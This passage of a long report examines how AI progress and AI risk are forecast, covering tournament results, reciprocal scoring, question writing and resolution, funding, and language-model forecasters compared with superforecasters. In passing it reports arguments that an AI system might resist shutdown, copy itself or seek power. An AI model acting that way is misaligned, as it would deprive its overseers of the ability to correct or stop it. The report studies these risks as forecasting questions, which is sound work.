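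Raising every forecast of AI progress because forecasters underestimated benchmark results could therefore make forecasts about jobs worse. Benchmark and economic questions need separate track records, and LEAP will soon start to build one for economic questions. Its panelists expect AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, four times the recent figure they saw. The actual share will give an early indication of whether they also underestimate how quickly the economy takes up AI.

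## What can be done with risk questions that cannot be scored in time?

LEAP's panelists should know by 2028 how much US electricity AI used in 2027, and they can adjust their views accordingly. People who forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 will get no such correction. Most of today's forecasters will be dead when that question resolves, so they can't be rewarded for a good score or learn from a bad one.

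The usual scoring rule also stops rewarding honest forecasts when the question is about human extinction. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* normally expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². If extinction happens, nobody is left to impose the first part of the penalty, so the forecaster only has to minimize (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who puts extinction at 20% would therefore do best to report 0%. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes the same problem with good outcomes. If the question is whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, a forecaster who wants the prize should say no, because the prize is worth least if the answer is yes.

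### The gap between the two groups

The organisers of the XPT asked about these risks anyway. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

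Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the median AI risk forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

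Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI risk and least about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The participants argued in teams through the tournament's four stages, and each team wrote up its main arguments. Those who expected little risk pointed to the difficulty of killing people in remote places and to the poor record of past predictions about AI. Those who expected more risk said that an AI system might resist being shut down and would need to succeed only once. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

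Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the change and six times after it. The comparison is rough, since the later question covered extinction from any cause and only 23 experts answered it.

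### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing score. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format as well. One often waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten the details by the time they came, and felt no connection to teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up weren't typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long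 worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

The numbers may also be less reliable than they seem. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its researchers expected the wording to matter less to the tournament's participants, but the team had not tested this.

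### The search for nearer questions

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, talked on video calls and searched for cruxes, which are questions resolving by about 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100.

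The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments. The disagreement did not come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration. But the institute expects one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

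Short-range indicators can be expected to narrow a long-range dispute only when the two sides disagree about the indicators, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose a concerned expert puts a long-range risk at 20%, would go to 30% if a dangerous ability appeared and to 10% if it didn't, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If a sceptic also gives the ability a 50% chance of appearing, both expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. If the sceptic gives it a 10% chance and they settle on the midpoint of 30%, the expert's expected estimate falls to 16%. In the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 such indicators.

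Both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes broader than extinction, including very low human well-being and large falls in population. These estimates are close partly because the definition is broader, so they don't show that the sceptics expect extinction at a later date.

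Such stubbornness may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they had changed their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Scoring people on what others will say

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict another group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

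People who are rewarded for agreeing can agree on a careless answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But if two of them know that the third always does the careful work, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable.

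That second condition is hard to meet for AI risk, where careful people have reached very different estimates. Suppose a forecaster privately puts the risk at 10% but expects the other group to say 1%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize will report 1%. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, forecasters also care about the truth and report a weighted average of the two figures, which would be 5.5% with equal weights. Forecasters in the model report honestly because it assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so no one has reason to expect others to err in a particular direction.

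Some other weaknesses are easier to fix. A forecaster might leave out an obscure article, thinking that the other team hasn't seen it. But if each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends to coordinate their answers.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast COVID-19, the weather, share prices and other matters less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to one of three ways of awarding $100 prizes: to the five most accurate forecasters, to the five who came closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal prizes), or by lottery. The median errors, in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal prizes and −0.34 for the lottery (lower is better).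 On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, accuracy prizes did slightly better than reciprocal ones (−0.61 against −0.51).

The experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes themselves, so they had an incentive to make the forecasts that others were trying to match accurate, and anyone could look up recent data on the questions.

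The method can also score answers to causal questions, which ordinary scoring methods cannot. In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how US COVID-19 deaths would change if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking holds up in hindsight. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk (2022)* proposes similar scoring for judgments about which questions are informative and which measures would reduce risk.

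For every date after 2030, the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The people who scored best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, said 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. These scores are weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This lowers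 their reciprocal scores but doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

### Chains of questions

Conditional trees, diagrams that McCaslin and colleagues built from expert interviews, break a distant risk into events that resolve sooner. Organisers can then score forecasts of the early events before the final outcome is known. This assumes that forecasters are right about how the events are connected and will change their minds as they said they would.

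Errors also multiply when a forecast is built from a chain of probabilities. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build a powerful kind of planning AI by 2070. He gave an 80% chance that they would then have strong incentives to build it, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to make than attractive but power-seeking ones, and 65% that some would then do damage on the order of $1 trillion. Multiplied together, these give 13.5%. If each figure were ten points lower, the result would be 6%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 25%. The third step, whether safe versions would be much harder to make, matters most for safety and is the hardest to turn into a question with a clear answer.

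Sempere describes another kind of chain, in which people forecast what a group will say later. In 2027, for example, an organiser could ask what LEAP's median expert will say in 2030 about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The question resolves in three years and rewards people for anticipating new evidence. This method assumes that the 2030 panel will be closer to the truth than today's, and it adds work and makes the forecast less direct. Participants in the adversarial collaboration already treated other people's changes of mind as evidence, since one highly informative crux for both sides was whether their peers would update.

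### Does near-term accuracy show whom to trust?

Another option is to give more weight to people who have done well on questions that have resolved. This assumes that their skill carries over to questions that haven't. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would barely have changed the group's answer.

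Accuracy on near-term AI questions is a good reason to trust someone's timeline but a weak reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on these questions and also expected more danger, so the record seems to favour their view. But there were only four such questions, and the two sides' main disagreement isn't about benchmark scores. Someone can predict exactly how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it would want to harm people or whether governments would stop it.

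More evidence will come in 2030. One XPT question resolves yes if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Most of the adversarial collaboration's cruxes also resolve in 2030.

Sempere doubts that good short-range forecasters suit these questions. They learn to expect slower change than most people do, a habit that is useful over six months but may be harmful over fifty years. The superforecasters' underestimates of progress on AI benchmarks fit this worry. But forecasters who assumed ever-faster progress have also missed badly, so dropping the habit would not clearly help.

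Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, there is a 67% chance that none happens in 20 years, and if none does, a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better record than one who always said 2%. Organisers can counter this by asking about many unrelated rare events. If 200 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is only about a 2% chance that none occurs, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% for an event that occurs.

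Sempere adds that forecasters get almost no practice at long-range questions. They can practise on past events whose outcomes they don't know, though he calls such shortcuts imperfect. He also cites a study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. But someone who gave 8% to events that happen 8% of the time would do about as well without knowing which ones to expect.

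Results also depend on which good forecasters an organiser picks. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects more dramatic change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. He also observes that hobbyists spend little time on each question because platforms pay them little or nothing. Paying them to spend more time is a sensible remedy, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their forecasts.

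His deepest objection is that the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone, in which case careful updating among the wrong ones won't help. He points out that even people who had worried about AI for years failed to foresee the rise of language models. He still doesn't think forecasting should stop, because alternatives such as scenario planning may assume even more about the future and give less warning when every scenario is wrong.

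### Reporting a disagreement that will not close

An organiser still has to publish a result. In the adversarial collaboration, the two final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Their mean is about 10%, but averaging their log odds gives 1.7%. Past results can show which formula works better on ordinary questions, but nothing can show this for questions that can't be scored in time, so the choice of formula would determine the answer.

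*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues for techniques that separate ignorance from chance. If a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A single figure in between would hide how little anyone knows about the die. Publishing the two groups' estimates of AI risk separately is similar to giving the range for the die.

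A wide range of estimates can still be enough for some decisions. When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

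## Who writes, settles and pays for the questions?

Even when a question resolves within months, someone has to word it so that nobody can dispute the answer, and someone has to find the answer when the deadline passes. Both jobs cost money, and several forecasting programmes have closed when their funding ran out.

### From a worry to a question

An official who worries that AI companies are becoming careless about safety might first draft the question "Will leading AI labs stop testing their models for dangerous abilities?" Two careful people could follow the news for a year and still disagree about the answer.

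Questions about "leading AI labs" need to define the phrase, and a list of today's names may miss a newcomer or an important Chinese company. Sempere's group counted a lab if, in the last two years, it had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time. This definition requires good records of training runs, which Sempere warns may not be available in future. A question writer can reduce that risk by listing the qualifying companies in the question when it opens, but the list will miss later arrivals.

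Testing is another problem, because it happens inside companies. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing a hard-to-define concept with a narrower event that is a good sign of it. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, a writer could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. For AI companies, the narrower event could be the publication of test results.

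Besides a deadline, Bosse and colleagues want every question to have a start date, a time zone and a source that is certain to exist when the deadline arrives. They adjust thresholds until the answer is as uncertain as possible. If nearly everyone expects one company to skip a report, the writer can ask about two. The official's worry might end up as this question:

"Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), will at least two of the companies listed below release a new AI model to customers without publishing, within 30 days, the results of a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks? Results count only if they are on the company's own website by 30 January 2028."

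Anyone can settle this version of the question, but it captures only part of the original concern. A company could satisfy it with a weak test, while one that tested thoroughly but published nothing would count as careless. One remedy, which Sempere credits to CSET, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This costs more, and forecasters may get bored with near-identical questions.

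Disputed terms cause the same trouble on a larger scale. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even simple quantities can be ambiguous, such as the number of computing operations a dollar buys. That number depends on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two, and on what a dollar means when, in Sempere's example, a start-up raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays it back to them for chips and data centres.

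### How questions break

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, about 9%, in its spring 2026 tournament for automated forecasters. Its historical annulment rate is about 8%, according to Bosse and colleagues.

Of the 30 questions Metaculus dropped, only one was among the 100 it also gave to ten professional forecasters, and 29 were among the other 227. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions mostly at random from the same supply, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The professionals had three days with each question and could comment on it, so they may have caught flaws while Metaculus could still fix them. If so, paying a few experienced people to read each question before it opens would be a cheap way to improve it.

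Even a carefully worded question can't be settled if the data it depends on are unavailable. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to check 100 questions that language models had written, and the expert thought three needed annulling, all for lack of data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the named sources didn't publish the data for the other two. Questions about AI are especially prone to this problem because many of the figures come from companies that can stop publishing them at any time.

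Benchmarks can also become unusable because models get too good at them, as happened with METR's old tasks. Annulling questions for this reason biases the record toward "no". Suppose 100 questions ask whether models will pass a certain score on 100 different tests, and models pass 40. The owners of 20 of those 40 tests retire them early for being too easy, and the organiser annuls the questions. Of the 80 questions left, 20 resolve yes, so a forecaster who always said 25% looks perfectly calibrated, though the correct figure was 40%. The question writer can avoid rewarding people who underestimate AI by stating in advance that a test retired for being too easy counts as passed.

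Some forecasters can exploit a question's format even when the question is clear. Metaculus asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and at first accepted forecasts for fractions of an aircraft. Some programs put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better knowledge of Airbus. People could not easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

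### Writing questions in bulk

A tournament needs hundreds of resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck, and writing them by hand is slow. IARPA wanted its ForeST programme to generate questions from signals in scientific papers and patents, and to have thousands of scientists and engineers help write and settle them. It is unclear how many of SciCast's questions came from papers and patents, or how good those were. Hanson wrote in *Announcing*, the post that launched the site, that SciCast had opened with over a hundred questions and hoped to have thousands soon, mostly from its users. By the end it had a little over 700.

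Templates are a quicker way to write questions. A program can take a series of public statistics and generate questions about whether each figure will be higher on a given date, as ForecastBench does for some of its questions. Bosse and colleagues object that such questions are often trivial or highly correlated. A template that asked for the top score on each of 50 AI benchmarks would also produce highly correlated questions, because one strong new model could determine most of the answers in a week.

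Language models can now write more varied questions from the news. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had models search the web, draft questions and refine the wording. Other models then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and ease of settling, and the system kept only the 1,499 of 14,073 drafts that got top marks on all three. Professional forecasters accepted 75% of a sample, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

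The expert's check of 100 questions implies that about 4% need annulling, half the historical rate at Metaculus. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the models may be no better than Metaculus's human writers at avoiding such questions. None of the 12 topics in the final set was AI, because the questions followed the news. To get questions about AI, an organiser would have to start from texts about AI.

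Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated questions on a larger scale to train a forecasting model. They had a language model write three questions about each of about 248,000 news articles, and kept 52,183 (7%) of the 744,963 results. A second model rejected 60% as invalid, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. Over 40% of the questions chosen after that contained the answer, so the model rewrote them. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became a worse forecaster.

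Questions written after the event can leak information in subtler ways. One was about who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording suggests that parliament would confirm somebody by then. Searching the text for the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, can't catch this because her name doesn't appear. Bosse and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only about future events, as ForecastBench does.

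Public sites supply fewer usable questions than they appear to. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026. Only about 3,900 were left after Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, removed duplicates, sport, weather, cryptocurrency prices and other unsuitable questions. Mantic instead generated 45,000 questions from the news. Training on these also improved its model's scores on the public sites' questions, which is good evidence that the two sets test similar skills.

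### Settling the answers

Finding the answers also takes time. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study averaged 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours, or eight working weeks.

They also used language models to settle the questions. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched for each answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. In the expert's sample of 100, the system gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions that it should have annulled. It annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, though the sample suggests about 45 were flawed.

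If two in 100 questions are settled wrongly, a forecaster who gave 95% to what really happened on every question would see their Brier score worsen from 0.0025 to about 0.02. That change is larger than the 0.015 gap between the best two models in the same study. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and it had also settled most of the questions. Organisers should avoid having a model settle questions it also forecasts, because its forecasts and its reading of the evidence may share the same mistakes.

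Answers are hardest to confirm when nothing happened, especially if the event would have drawn little attention. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but someone searching for evidence that an agency added five names to a sanctions list could miss it. The question about AI companies has this problem because its answer depends on an absence of reports, so it names the websites where such reports would appear.

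### When the money stops

When IARPA replaced DAGGRE with SciCast, the team rebuilt the software from scratch. SciCast then lost its main funding when ForeST ended in 2015. The team expected to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but it was still closed in January 2016.

Another site lasted longer by changing hosts. CSET at Georgetown University started it as Foretell, and it then moved to a research laboratory at the University of Maryland under the name INFER. In February 2024 it moved to RAND, a US research organisation, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025 RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since ended, and RAND keeps its website as a read-only archive.

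The archive lists 409 published questions, of which 298 received scores. RAND doesn't explain why the other 111 weren't scored. Some may have been flawed, and others may still have been open when the site closed. The archive includes the forecasters' rankings and the history of the crowd's combined forecast on each scored question. To test a different way of combining forecasts, researchers would also need each person's forecasts, which IARPA released for the Good Judgment Project.

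Philanthropic funding has also become less certain. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. The closure interrupted a plan to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and reasoning, including some that write questions or break vague ones into parts. Its *Request for Proposals* closed to applications in early February, and less than three weeks later the funder warned that it would support fewer projects than planned.

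Sempere adds that projects end when the person running them moves on. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because a question about 2040 may outlast both its organiser and its grant. Settling 300 old questions at 13 minutes each would take only 65 hours. The organiser could set aside money for this work at the start and name another institution to do it.

### Has anyone used the forecasts?

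There is little public evidence that these forecasts have changed decisions. RAND (2024) describes several groups that asked for them but names no decision that changed as a result. One team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 election. Another studied whether China could make advanced chip-making machines despite US export controls, and a member of that team said the results would help inform policy proposals on AI. An unnamed part of the US government wanted forecasts on conflicts, economic crises and China's AI technology.

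*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, puts the effective altruism movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. The writer argues that this much money should have produced visibly better decisions by now. Two people who work in forecasting replied with examples of its use, but neither could give details. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, said the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute said its work had informed AI companies' rules for handling more capable models, and that it had advised senior US national security officials.

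Outsiders can't check these accounts, and both come from organisations that depend on demand for forecasts. But officials and companies often keep such advice secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the forecasts have no influence.

The clearest public case involves the funder Coefficient Giving. According to the institute's head, it invited proposals for better AI benchmarks partly because XPT participants predicted that models would soon reach top scores on most existing ones. The funder's announcement cites the tournament. The forecasts were useful even though participants had underestimated how quickly scores would rise.

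Part of the problem is the choice of questions. Sempere points out that Metaculus's tournament on AI progress began with questions few people need answered before making a decision, such as how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. He suggests asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though such questions are harder to settle. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasts to the methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

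A forecast can change a decision only if it might cross the point at which somebody would act differently. Suppose an agency would set up an emergency team if the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year were above 10%. If every plausible estimate lies between 30% and 60%, the agency can set up the team without running a forecasting tournament. But if estimates run from 5% to 20%, a better forecast could determine whether it sets up the team.

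An organiser could ask the agency to write down its threshold before the forecasts arrive and to record afterwards what it did. If the subject is secret, the agency could publish that record a few years later.

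## Do language models now forecast as well as the best people?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best forecasting systems now score about as well as teams of elite forecasters. The evidence is much thinner for other kinds of question, including questions about AI. A forecasting system, which tournaments call a bot, is a language model together with its search tools, prompts and method of combining several answers. Many of the earlier programmes' problems arose because people had limited time, a constraint that affects these systems much less. Metaculus (2026) reports that the 15 best systems in its autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question.

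### Why past events make a poor test

The quickest way to test a system is to ask it about events that have already happened. An organiser can score hundreds of these forecasts in an afternoon, while a live test takes months. But a model may have read about the outcome in its training text, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome. Web searches can also reveal the outcome, because search engines sometimes misdate articles and return newer pages in a search limited to older ones.

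In tests on past questions, a few leaked answers can decide whether a system beats human forecasters. Suppose a system would score 0.120 without leaks, where lower is better. If it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores zero on those, its average falls to 0.108. In one such test, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median scored 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A system that read 20 results per question would meet a leak on about 28% of questions if the leaks were spread evenly, though they probably cluster on a few questions. These figures don't prove that leaks explain the result, but a lead of 0.003 means little when leaks could have produced it. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, which they said were too few to separate the system from the market.

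Another claim of parity is based on 177 past Metaculus questions, on which a system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The system scored 0.0999 before its developers recalibrated its probabilities, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. According to Metaculus, the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

### How ForecastBench compares people and models

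ForecastBench avoids these leaks by asking only about future events. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives models 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which are based on public statistics, such as whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over 30 days than the recent average. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's platform, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

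The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and today's systems have answered none of those questions, so the comparison depends on how well the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty.

A forecast's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the question's difficulty, which for a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the adjusted scores from ForecastBench's published data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecaster median scored 0.083 and market prices scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. A system from the company Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on later questions. By this measure Cassi's system did slightly better than the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

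Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from other forecasters' scores. If an unchanged model scores 0.15 in one round and 0.12 in a later one, the later questions were probably about 0.03 easier. The full calculation estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. An unchanged model's knowledge of current events also becomes outdated, which would make later questions look harder than they are, so the institute drops models from the calculation a year after their training data ends. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 therefore relies on several generations of models, and errors can build up from one generation to the next.

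In October 2025, the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year. It then opened the test to outside systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the lead had shrunk to 0.017 by January 2026.

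| Date | Questions | Superforecasters' lead over the best system (Brier points) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | All | 0.017 |
| April 2026 | Market only | 0.020 |
| August 2026 | Market only | −0.005 |

The April figure comes from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which gives superforecasters 80.3 and the nearest system 75.8 on the Brier Index, a 0-to-100 scale where higher is better. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so these convert to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. The superforecasters made no new forecasts after that, but by August their index had fallen to 75.6 because the average market question had become harder. Index scores therefore can't be compared across months, though gaps in Brier points can.

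### The parity dispute

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), published in early July, describes meeting a start-up founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. It also reports that another founder's system was beating the stock market by 25%. These stories are weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it.

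Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by luck 41% of the time. The figure was 15% or 16% for xAI's systems and 14% for Google DeepMind's. A figure of 14% does not rule out equal accuracy, but a slightly less accurate system might also produce it. The institute said the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for AI.

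Systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on an early leaderboard for those questions by July. Dataset questions suit computers because they mostly require looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers closer to human judgment.

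Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. The company, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts and loses business if customers decide that a program is just as good, but its objections still deserve answers.

ForecastBench's human scores are two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave one forecast for each question, working largely alone and with little updating. Teamwork and frequent updating improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, so the ForecastBench median probably understates what a superforecaster team can do. The gain from teamwork may be modest, though, because taking the median of 39 people's forecasts already provides some of the same benefit.

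The age of the scores matters less for market questions, because the market price provides a common, though imperfect, standard. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because well-funded AI systems now trade in these markets, beating the market by 0.017 is harder today than it was then, and the test underestimates the systems. It overestimates them if prices have become less accurate.

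The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another single round would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers nominate the questions.

**Systems may copy the market.** ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from about ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025 the institute found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers typically differed from the price by half a percentage point. Cassi's system makes its own forecast, compares it with the price and reconsiders if the two differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap that remained in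 January.

Using the market price is sensible, and the superforecasters saw it too. One wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". But an organiser learns nothing new from a forecast that copies the price. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the price shown would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price.

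The institute's own models depended heavily on being given the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, still worse than copying the price. These models could not search the web, so the result is weak evidence about Cassi's system, but it is a reason for caution about model forecasts on AI questions that no market covers. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and reached a similar conclusion about leading models. It found that superforecasters added about ten times as much information as the models, but it could judge superforecasters only on the 2024 round.

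Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which a system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. But going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The Federal Reserve also sets rates only eight times a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 covers about 14 decisions.

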